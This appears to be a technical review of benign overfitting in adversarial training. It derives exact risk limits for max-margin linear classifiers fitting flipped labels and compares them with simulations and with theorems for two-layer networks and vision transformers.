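Most of the risk bounds for flipped labels require the dimension d to be at least of order n², where n is the sample size, or about 1,000,000 for 1,000 examples. The proofs of those bounds fail when d grows in proportion to n, such as at two or ten times n. Exact formulas can replace the bounds in this setting because random quantities settle to predictable values as n and d grow. These formulas show that the excess risk of a max-margin classifier that fits flipped labels does not vanish, even without an adversary.

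### Why the earlier proofs fail

When d is twice n, any two noise vectors are still nearly orthogonal, but the other vectors' combined contribution to an example's score is typically 71% as large as that of the example's own noise vector. This departure from orthogonality also appears in the eigenvalues of the matrix of inner products between noise vectors, divided by d. They would all be one if the vectors were exactly orthogonal, but by a standard result on random matrices, they range from about 0.09 to 2.9 at d = 2n.

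When the dimension d is only a few times the sample size n, some training points also stop being support vectors. In the exact theory, a correctly labelled example is a support vector with probability Φ(γ − a), where γ is the training margin and a is the alignment. For weak signals, γ is about √(d/n), so the expected number of examples that are not support vectors is roughly n·exp(−d/(2n)). This number falls below one once d exceeds about 2n log n, which is about 13,800 for n = 1,000.

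The rough estimate agrees with proven results for a single Gaussian cloud. Hsu, Muthukumar and Xu (2020), in *On the proliferation of support vectors in high dimensions*, showed that a dimension of order n log n is enough for every example to be a support vector. Ardeshir, Sanford and Hsu (2021), in *Support vector machines and linear regression coincide with very high-dimensional features*, proved that the dimension must grow faster than n and found a sharp transition around 2n log n for Gaussian inputs. They conjecture that the version of the problem with a 1-norm penalty, which is the relevant one for maximum-norm attacks, needs a much higher dimension.

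Below the transition, the max-margin classifier no longer equals the minimum-norm interpolator, so the interpolator's explicit formula no longer applies to it. Chatterji and Long's proof also fails, because it relies on the training losses staying balanced. Here, as training continues, the loss of a point outside the margin becomes negligible next to that of a support vector.

### Replacing a random problem with a scalar one

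Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi derive their threshold for robust separability, beyond which no linear classifier robustly interpolates the training data. They assume clean labels, a fixed ratio n/d and a bounded signal strength. Their main tool is the convex Gaussian min-max theorem, which extends an inequality Gordon proved in 1988.

1. Treat training as a contest. The learner picks a weight vector w of length at most one, and an opponent puts non-negative weights bᵢ on the examples whose scores fall short of the budget ε. The noise enters only through the sum Σ bᵢ(ξᵢ·w), which involves n times d random numbers.
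2. Replace this sum with ‖w‖₂(g·b) + ‖b‖₂(h·w), where g and h are vectors of n and d independent standard normal variables. Because the contest is convex in w and concave in b, the theorem guarantees that both versions have the same limiting value.
3. Fix the cosine k of the angle between w and μ. The learner's best choice for the rest of w is to point it along h, which offsets a total squared shortfall of d(1 − k²). The opponent's best choice is to weight each example by its shortfall.
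4. Replace the sum over examples with an average, by the law of large numbers.

The data are then robustly separable if some k satisfies

(n/d)·F(ε − k‖μ‖₂) < 1 − k²,

where F(m) is the mean of the square of max(m + z, 0), for a standard normal z. The left-hand side measures how far the examples fall short when the classifier relies on the signal alone, and the right-hand side measures how much the remaining directions can make up. The largest feasible ε is the training margin γ, and the k that attains it gives the alignment, a = k‖μ‖₂.

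For other norms, both the direction and the length of μ matter. The scalar problem below the threshold then has seven unknowns. Three describe the classifier (its component along μ, its length and its dual norm), and the other four are multipliers that enforce constraints.

Flipped labels fit into the same argument, although Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi do not include them. A flipped example's signed input is centred at −μ instead of μ, so F(ε − k‖μ‖₂) becomes

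(1−η)F(ε − k‖μ‖₂) + ηF(ε + k‖μ‖₂).

The table gives the resulting thresholds for a signal strength of one. Data with fewer examples per dimension than the threshold are robustly separable with probability tending to one, and data with more are not.

| 2-norm budget ε | Largest n/d, clean labels | Largest n/d, a tenth flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.70 | 2.64 |
| 0.5 | 1.51 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.62 |

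Even in the last row, where no classifier can beat a constant guess on test data, training can reach perfect robust accuracy.

### What adversarial training does to standard accuracy

Below the threshold, training converges to the robust max-margin classifier. Above it, Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi prove that all minimisers of the loss have the same standard accuracy and the same robust accuracy. They checked their predictions on simulated data with 400 dimensions and a signal strength of about one, averaging 100 trials per setting, and found a near-perfect match.

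For 2-norm attacks, with half as many examples as dimensions and a signal strength of one, their formulas give a standard accuracy of 68.0% at every training budget up to the threshold of 1.29. A classifier pointing along μ has a standard accuracy of 84.1%. Robust accuracy falls steadily as the budget grows, to 49% at a budget of 0.5 and 30% at 1.

Beyond the threshold, training against a larger budget raises standard accuracy because it moves the classifier from the max-margin direction towards a better one. At a large enough budget, the penalty drives all the weights to zero. Just below that budget, the weights are small and the loss is almost linear in them, so its minimiser points along the average of the signed inputs. In the example, the weights vanish at a budget of 1.73, and the averaging classifier has a standard accuracy of 71.8%. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi compare the two methods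 and find that averaging has better robust accuracy against 2-norm attacks, usually by a small amount.

Under maximum-norm attacks, by contrast, adversarial training with a budget below the threshold lowers standard accuracy. For the same ratio, and with signal coordinates drawn from a Gaussian distribution as in the simulations, solving the scalar problem gives a threshold of about 2.07/√d. As the training budget rises from zero to this value, standard accuracy falls from 68.0% to about 64.6%. Robust accuracy at that budget is 28%, compared with 12% after ordinary training, though both are worse than guessing.

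Above the threshold, standard accuracy first rises, probably because the classifier no longer has to fit every example, as under 2-norm attacks. It then falls because soft-thresholding eventually discards coordinates that carry signal. Just before the weights vanish, only the coordinate with the largest average remains. Where accuracy starts to fall depends on n/d. Accuracy rises and falls similarly under attacks bounded in the 1-norm, but averaging is a poor alternative there because its robust accuracy tends to zero in high dimension. The dual norm is the largest weight, and the largest of d noisy weights grows with d relative to a typical one.

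Taheri, Pedarsani and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, independently analysed the same limit with a ridge penalty on the squared length of the weights. They cover the two-cloud model without flips, and also a single Gaussian cloud whose labels follow a rule that may be random, such as logistic regression. In their maximum-norm experiments, with 200 dimensions and a very small penalty, the best training budget usually exceeded the test budget, by a wider margin when data were scarce. For 2-norm budgets up to the signal strength, they prove that robust error in the two-cloud model approaches the best achievable value as n/d goes to infinity, which is the opposite of the overparameterised limit. The classifier does not fit the noise in any sense there.

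### Fitting flipped labels at a fixed ratio

The scalar condition with flips shows directly how much interpolation increases risk. The next table compares the exact limits with the formulas for exactly orthogonal noise, at a signal strength of 5 and a noise rate of 0.1. The best possible risk is 0.100 in both of the last two columns. The classifier robustly interpolates the training data at a 2-norm budget of 1 in every row.

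| d/n | Margin: exact | Margin: orthogonal | Alignment: exact | Alignment: orthogonal | Clean examples that are support vectors | Standard risk | Robust risk, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04 | 1.61 | 1.23 | 1.24 | 42% | 0.187 | 0.465 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 2.22 | 1.56 | 1.64 | 58% | 0.148 | 0.360 |
| 10 | 4.07 | 4.29 | 2.34 | 2.45 | 96% | 0.108 | 0.181 |
| 50 | 7.89 | 7.97 | 2.10 | 2.13 | 100% | 0.114 | 0.221 |

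The orthogonal formula overstates the margin by more than half at d = n, but its alignment is accurate to within about 5% throughout, partly by luck. If every example had to be a support vector, interference between the noise vectors would multiply the orthogonal alignment by √(1 − n/d), giving 1.16 at d = 2n and zero at d = n. This happens to the minimum-norm interpolator, but the max-margin classifier avoids it because clean examples can lie beyond the margin, where they need no correction. Nearly all the flipped examples remain support vectors (99.95% at d = 2n).

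The same freedom helps explain why Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi and Taheri and colleagues all found no double-descent peak for adversarially trained linear classifiers with decreasing losses. In double descent, which occurs in many models, test error peaks where the training data just become possible to fit and then falls again.

No row of the table comes close to benign overfitting. The alignment peaks at about 2.4, when d is roughly 15 to 20 times n, so the standard risk never drops below about 0.106. If the signal strength is bounded, every classifier's robust risk exceeds η by at least (1−2η)Φ(ε − ‖μ‖₂), which does not shrink to zero as n and d grow. For example, with a signal strength of one and a tenth of the labels flipped, the lowest possible risk is 0.227 even without an adversary.

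A stronger signal helps only up to a point, because classifiers that fit the flipped labels can reach an alignment of at most about √(d/(ηn)), which is constant when d/n and η are fixed. For the max-margin classifier with a tenth of the labels flipped, the exact limit of the alignment as the signal grows is 1.87 at d = 2n, which leaves a standard risk of 0.125. At d = 10n the limit is 4.10, and the standard risk is within 0.0001 of η, so the overfitting is for practical purposes harmless on clean inputs. But a 2-norm adversary with a budget of about 4 can still make the classifier misclassify half of the correctly labelled points, however far apart the clouds are.

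Training against a budget too large to satisfy does much better here. At a signal strength of 5 with d = 2n, the weights vanish at a budget of 4.24. Just below that budget, the classifier is close to the average of the signed inputs. That average has an alignment of 4.71, three times that of the max-margin classifier. The classifier's standard risk and its robust risk at ε = 1 are both 0.100 to three decimals. It achieves this by misclassifying almost all the training examples with flipped labels, so it is robust without overfitting.

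### Exact results with noisy labels and structured inputs

Several later analyses do include label noise, but they model the inputs as a single Gaussian cloud. The label is the sign of a linear score of the input plus random noise, so label errors are concentrated near the true boundary instead of being equally likely everywhere. *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2024) allows general covariance matrices for the inputs and lets both the attack and the defence give different weights to different directions. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi's extension to unequal variances is narrower because it requires μ to be an eigenvector of the covariance matrix.

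Tanner and colleagues prove that the robust error levels off at a constant as n/d grows, and that this constant is zero only when there is no label noise and no test-time attack. Some of the error is unavoidable because the data form a single cloud with no gap between the classes. If the true score has variance one and the adversary can move it by 0.1, about 8% of inputs lie within reach of the true boundary. Tanner and colleagues also find that when all features are equally informative and equally exposed to attack, the effect of the training budget shrinks like d/n, so the budget stops mattering with abundant data. With several kinds of feature, it continues to matter. Protecting features that are irrelevant to the label does not reduce accuracy, but protecting informative ones creates a trade-off.

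These results describe a classifier trained with a ridge penalty, which need not fit the noisy labels. They therefore apply to benign overfitting only when the penalty vanishes and the data are robustly separable. The same limitation applies to *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues, 2024), which compares penalties after tuning their strength. Against maximum-norm attacks, a 1-norm penalty performs better than a squared 2-norm penalty when data are scarce and the attack budget is large. With as many examples as dimensions, the best exponent in the penalty moves smoothly from 2 to 1 as the budget grows. Taheri and colleagues write that their own formulas "do not perfectly demonstrate" benign overfitting.

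An adversary can succeed by erasing the signal or by exploiting what the classifier memorised. In *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025) separate the two by allowing only shifts that leave the true score unchanged. When the true rule is linear, these are the shifts orthogonal to its weight vector. They derive exact error formulas for the single-cloud model, with noisy labels allowed, and find that overparameterisation can help or hurt depending on the measure and the regime.

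Their geometric argument also applies to two clouds. A 2-norm adversary restricted to shifts orthogonal to μ can still lower a normalised score by ε√(1 − k²), where k is the cosine of the angle between the classifier and μ. In the example with d = 2n and a signal strength of 5, k is 0.31, so the restricted adversary can lower the score by 95% as much as an unrestricted one. Almost all of the classifier's vulnerability therefore lies in directions that carry no information about the class.

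## Do experiments agree, and do the conditions carry over to neural networks?

Simulations of the two-cloud model confirm that an adversarially trained linear classifier can fit wrong labels and still have nearly optimal risk. But they use perturbation budgets far below what the classifier should tolerate, so they don't test the largest perturbation it can withstand. A theorem for two-layer networks has much the same conditions as the linear one. On real images, however, adversarial training often overfits harmfully.

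### Simulations of the linear classifier

Chen and colleagues drew 50 training examples from two unit-variance Gaussian clouds and flipped a tenth of the labels. They varied the dimension d up to 2,500, spread the signal evenly over the coordinates, and set its strength to d^0.2, d^0.3 or d^0.4. They trained for 1,000 steps against perturbations with a 2-norm of at most 0.1 or a maximum norm of at most 0.01, and averaged the results over ten runs. The training error reached zero in every setting.

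With the two stronger signals, the standard and robust risks both fell steadily towards 0.1 as the dimension d grew. With a signal of d^0.2, both risks fell at first and then rose. Chen and colleagues take this as support for their condition that the signal must grow faster than d^(1/4).

The table gives the predictions of the idealised formula for the max-margin classifier under 2-norm attacks.

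| Signal strength | Dimension d | ρ | Tolerated budget ε* | Standard risk | Robust risk, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d^0.2 | 500 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 0.135 | 0.145 |
| d^0.2 | 2,500 | 0.46 | 2.0 | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| d^0.3 | 500 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 0.101 | 0.102 |
| d^0.3 | 2,500 | 2.2 | 5.2 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| d^0.4 | 500 | 14 | 3.7 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| d^0.4 | 2,500 | 10 | 8.0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

The formula agrees with the simulations for the two stronger signals. For d^0.2, it also predicts a rise, but only above about 4,900 dimensions, beyond the simulated range.

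The earlier rise probably comes from the starting weights. The theorem assumes that training starts from zero, but the simulations started from random weights with standard deviation 1/√d, which form a vector of length about 1. Ordinary gradient descent never changes the part of this vector that lies outside the span of the training inputs, and with such small budgets the adversarial penalty shrinks it only slightly. At d = 2,500, the training scores should reach about 8 after 1,000 steps. With a training margin of about 7.9, the learned part of the weight vector is then also only about 1 long. The random part therefore lowers the alignment from 2.0 to about 1.4 and raises the standard risk to about 0.16. At d = 1,000 the learned part is longer, and the same rough estimate gives a risk of 0.15. (This assumes that the loss is a sum over examples, as in the published algorithm. If the code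 averaged the loss, the starting weights would matter even more.)

The simulations don't meet the theorem's conditions. Their largest dimension is n², or 2,500, but the theorem requires at least a large constant times n² log n, and n² log n alone is about 9,800. The theorem also requires d to be a large multiple of n‖μ‖², more than 40 times in the proof. With 50 examples and a signal ‖μ‖ of d^0.3, d would have to exceed about 180 million. The noise rate of 0.1 is also higher than the proof allows, and the step size of 0.001 is 125 times 1/(dn) at d = 2,500. The simulations therefore suggest that benign overfitting occurs well outside the proven range, as one would expect from the later work of Hashimoto and colleagues.

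The experiments are much less informative about robustness. At d = 2,500 and a signal of d^0.3, a budget of 0.1 is only 2% of the idealised tolerated budget, so almost any classifier with a low standard risk would also have a low robust risk. A budget of 5.2, about half the signal strength, would have tested robustness better, because the formula predicts a robust risk of 0.55 there, while a classifier pointing along μ would still have a risk of 0.100.

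In further runs with d = 200 and a signal of d^0.3, Chen and colleagues compared 2-norm budgets of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2. Robust risk generally rose with the budget, in line with the formula's values of 0.117, 0.122 and 0.128. The standard-risk curves overlapped almost completely, as expected given that a 2-norm training budget does not change the limiting classifier.

The theorem doesn't cover the maximum-norm attack used in some of the runs. At d = 2,500, a shift of 0.01 in every coordinate lowers a normalised score by about 0.4, four times as much as the 2-norm attack. For the weakest signal, this raises the predicted robust risk from 0.125 to 0.150. A shift this small doesn't change the classifier much, because soft-thresholding at 0.01 removes little of the noise in the average training input, which is about 0.14 per coordinate.

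### Robust overfitting on images

Overfitting often harms adversarially trained image networks. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that the robust test error typically reaches a minimum soon after the first cut in the learning rate and then rises, while the robust training loss keeps falling. They call this robust overfitting. The table compares the lowest robust test error during training with the error at the end, with pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1.

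| Data set | Attack norm | Budget | Lowest error | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | maximum | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2-norm | 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | maximum | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | maximum | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |
| ImageNet | 2-norm | 76/255 | 63.0% | 94.8% |

Stopping training early, at the best point, worked as well as the more elaborate training methods of the time. Penalties on the weights and most forms of data augmentation did no better than early stopping. Changing the size of the network did not remove the effect.

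Wang and colleagues see no conflict with theorems on benign overfitting, because those theorems assume a particular data distribution and a limited budget. They also cite studies in which small budgets prevented robust overfitting. But budget size cannot be the whole explanation, because the largest rise in the table, on ImageNet, occurred under the smaller of the two 2-norm budgets.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the distribution of the images affects overfitting. They fitted a Gaussian mixture to CIFAR-10, kept only the images with high probability under it, and adversarially trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on them. Overfitting was much less severe than on the original data, and they describe it as essentially benign when the network only had to distinguish airplanes from automobiles.

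This result shows that robust overfitting depends on the data, but it does not show that the Gaussian shape is the reason. The filter also removes unusual images, which are probably the hardest to classify and the ones a network would have to memorise. Testing equally easy images chosen in some other way could separate the two explanations, but Chen and colleagues report no such test. They also do not mention flipping any labels in this experiment, so it does not directly test whether a network can fit wrong labels harmlessly.

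Hard images may harm a network in the same way as wrong labels. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) identifies a subset of training examples that it calls unlearnable and randomly shuffles their labels. The network still reached nearly 100% robust training accuracy on them, and its robust test accuracy changed over training as it had with the correct labels. So fitting these examples did the same damage whether their labels were right or wrong. If the Gaussian filter removes mostly such examples, it would reduce overfitting for the same reason that removing flipped labels would.

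The linear model can reproduce robust overfitting when the signal is strong and some labels are wrong. For instance, a classifier might be trained against a 2-norm budget of 50 on 100 examples in 100,000 dimensions, with a signal strength of 200 and a tenth of the labels flipped. The budget it tolerates falls from 196 after the first step to about 40 once it fits the flipped labels, so robust test error at a budget of 50 rises from about 0.1 to nearly 1. Standard test error stays near 0.1. Early stopping would prevent this, as it does for image networks, but that similarity alone does not prove that the cause is the same.

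### A theorem for two-layer networks

Wang and colleagues proved that two-layer networks can robustly fit noisy labels and still have nearly optimal robust risk. Their network computes

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ aₛ φ(wₛ·x),

where m is the number of hidden units, φ is the activation function, and half of the output weights aₛ are +1 and half −1. Training changes only the first-layer weights wₛ, by gradient descent on the logistic loss at the worst-case inputs. The data come from two clouds with independent noise coordinates, as in the linear theorem, with the further assumption that the noise density is strongly log-concave, which holds for Gaussian noise.

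For a large constant C, the main conditions are:

- The dimension is at least Cn‖μ‖² and at least Cn²(log(n/δ) + ε²), where δ bounds the probability of failure.
- The noise rate is at most 1/C.
- The budget ε is at most the signal strength.
- The random starting weights are so small that the first training step outweighs them.

Smooth activations also require ‖μ‖⁴ ≥ Cd. This excludes weaker signals, with ‖μ‖ between (d/n)^(1/4) and d^(1/4), for which linear classifiers can overfit harmlessly on unperturbed inputs. For ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and similar activations, the requirement is ‖μ‖⁴ ≥ C²d/n up to a logarithm, which matches the threshold for linear classifiers.

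After enough steps, the robust training loss is as small as desired and the network classifies every training example as labelled under every allowed perturbation. Its standard risk is at most η + 2exp(−cn‖μ‖⁴/d) for a constant c. If

ε/‖μ‖ ≤ (1/C)√(n‖μ‖²/d),

its robust risk is at most

η + 2exp(−c(√n‖μ‖²/(C√d) − ε)²),

with c again standing for a constant. The square root in the condition on ε is √ρ, so this bound has the same form as the sharper version of the linear bound.

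The guaranteed budget is small. Since d must be at least Cn‖μ‖², √ρ is at most 1/√C, and the guaranteed budget is at most C^(−3/2) times the signal strength. For smooth activations, the proof takes C to be at least about 32, so the guaranteed budget is less than 0.6% of the signal strength. For budgets between this and the full signal strength, the theorem guarantees robust interpolation and a low standard risk but gives no bound on the robust risk.

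The conditions carry over from linear classifiers largely because the network's training dynamics are, as Wang and colleagues describe them, nearly linear. After the first training step, the network already fits every training label robustly. The proof then shows that the training losses stay balanced, as they do in the linear case. The worst-case inputs also stay close to the span of the training data, which limits how much they can distort the signal.

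Widening a network does not help satisfy the condition on d, because d is the number of input coordinates, not the number of parameters. The two are equal in a linear classifier. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 coordinates each, so d falls short of n² by a factor of about 800,000. Wang and colleagues give medical data, such as MRI scans or DNA sequences from a few patients, as a more natural setting.

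### Simulations of two-layer networks

Wang and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,000 hidden units on 100 examples from two Gaussian clouds, a tenth of them mislabelled. The signal lay in one coordinate. In their first experiment, they varied the signal strength from 1 to 10 and the dimension from 1,000 to 18,000, and set the 2-norm perturbation budget to a tenth of the signal strength. Robust training accuracy was 100%.

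They report a transition in clean test accuracy where d is of order ‖μ‖⁴ and one in robust accuracy where d is of order ‖μ‖². Their theorem gives the same scalings when n is fixed and the perturbation budget is a fixed fraction of the signal strength.

But for a linear max-margin classifier on the same data, the idealised formula does not give the second power in this range. The table lists the signal strength needed to keep each risk at 0.227.

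| Dimension d | Needed for standard risk | Needed for robust risk, ε = ‖μ‖/10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| 18,000 | 4.2 | 5.5 |

Between these two rows, d grows roughly like the signal strength to the power 4.8 for standard risk and 4.4 for robust risk. The powers are similar because the budget never exceeds 1, which is no more than the standard deviation of the normalised test scores. The second power should appear only when the budget is much larger than this standard deviation. Since the budget is a tenth of the signal strength, that requires signals well above 20. So the experiment agrees with the theory that robust accuracy needs a stronger signal, but the reported exponent is weak evidence for the theorem's scaling.

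A second experiment fixed the signal strength at 5 and raised the budget to as much as 45% of it. In higher dimensions, the network's robust accuracy fell to a given level at a smaller budget. This experiment is a better test of robustness because its budgets come close to the idealised limit for a linear classifier, which is 49% of the signal strength at d = 1,000 and 40% at d = 6,000.

Wang and colleagues also trained networks on 100 correctly labelled MNIST images to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They rescaled every image to a chosen length, which they treated as the signal strength, and varied the dimension by reducing the resolution. They again report transitions at ‖μ‖⁴ and ‖μ‖².

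Rescaling the images to a different length changes the signal and the natural variation between images by the same factor, so it leaves the signal-to-noise ratio unchanged. The perturbation budget also changes by that factor, because it was a fixed share of the length. A network can undo the rescaling by adjusting its first-layer weights, so the best achievable robust accuracy is the same at every length. But the learning-rate schedule was the same for every length, so the length affects how far training gets in 1,000 steps. The transition along the length axis must therefore come from the speed of training, and it does not test the theorem's condition on signal strength.

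Chen and colleagues also trained two-layer ReLU networks on the data from their linear simulations, with the same small perturbation budgets. The risks followed very similar trends, and the training error again reached zero.

### Vision transformers

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and uses attention to weight each patch. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* analyses a simplified version with one attention layer followed by a linear output. Each input has M patches, one of which contains a signal while the others contain only Gaussian noise. The signal is one of two perpendicular vectors of length ‖μ‖, depending on the class. The adversary may shift each patch by up to ε in the 2-norm.

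The paper states its conditions in terms of N·SNR², where N is the number of examples and SNR is ‖μ‖ divided by the typical length of a noise patch. This quantity is the pooled signal-to-noise ratio ρ, with T now standing for the total noise variance of a single patch. The results depend on the budget:

| Budget | Condition on ρ | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| At most of order ‖μ‖/log h | at least a constant | Attention learns to find the signal patch, and training resembles training without an adversary |
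| Larger, up to a constant share of ‖μ‖ | at least of order 1/(target training loss) | Attention stays nearly uniform, and the network behaves like a linear model |
| At least ‖μ‖ | any | Every classifier has a robust risk of at least 0.25 |

Here h is the internal dimension of the attention layer. In the first two cases the robust training loss reaches its target, and the robust risk is at most exp(−c(‖μ‖ − ε)²/σ²), where σ² is the noise variance per coordinate. Training takes M times as many steps in the linear regime.

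The true limit on the budget is lower than ‖μ‖. The two signal vectors are perpendicular, so their midpoint is only ‖μ‖/√2, or about 0.71‖μ‖, from each. An adversary with that budget can move the signal patch to the midpoint for both classes, which gives every classifier a robust risk of at least one half. In the second case, the budget must therefore be a constant fraction of ‖μ‖ below 0.71, although the paper describes its range of budgets as almost tight.

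The collapse to a linear model lowers the limit further. With uniform attention, the signal patch contributes a fraction 1/M of the output, but the adversary can shift all M patches. If we ignore the noise, a linear model then tolerates a budget of at most ‖μ‖/(√2·M), which is 35% of the signal length for two patches and 4% for sixteen.

This may explain an experiment in the paper with two patches and 25 examples. At a perturbation budget of 2% of the signal length, the network learned to attend to the signal patch. At 10%, attention stayed spread out and the training loss still fell to zero, but more slowly. At 50%, the loss did not fall. The paper links the failure at 50% to its impossibility result, but that result begins only at 100%. More likely, 50% is more than a network with uniform attention can withstand.

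The data model contains no flipped labels, so the theorem covers only the memorisation of input noise. This omission matters because the linear regime requires a large ρ. A large ρ helps a linear max-margin classifier when labels are clean, but when a tenth of them are flipped, the perturbation it tolerates falls to 13% of the signal strength at ρ = 100. If the collapsed transformer behaves similarly, the large ρ that makes it robust with clean labels would make it fragile when it has to fit wrong ones.

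The paper's other experiments vary the number of examples and the amount of added noise, on synthetic data and on images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. On the synthetic data, a boundary along which ρ is roughly constant separates high accuracy from low, as the theorem predicts. On the images, clean and robust accuracy improve with more examples and less noise, including in a full-size vision transformer with only its last attention layer trained. Almost any successful learning method would show this improvement, so it is weaker evidence for the theorem than the boundary on the synthetic data.

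Kumano's work on linear transformers does not address noisy labels. The transformer infers each new task from correctly labelled examples, and it does not have to fit them. Kumano finds that adversarial training across tasks can be necessary for the best robustness even with unlimited data, but standard training gives an equally robust classifier when the noise has the same variance in every direction. In experiments on Tiny ImageNet with correct labels, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8% and lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0%.
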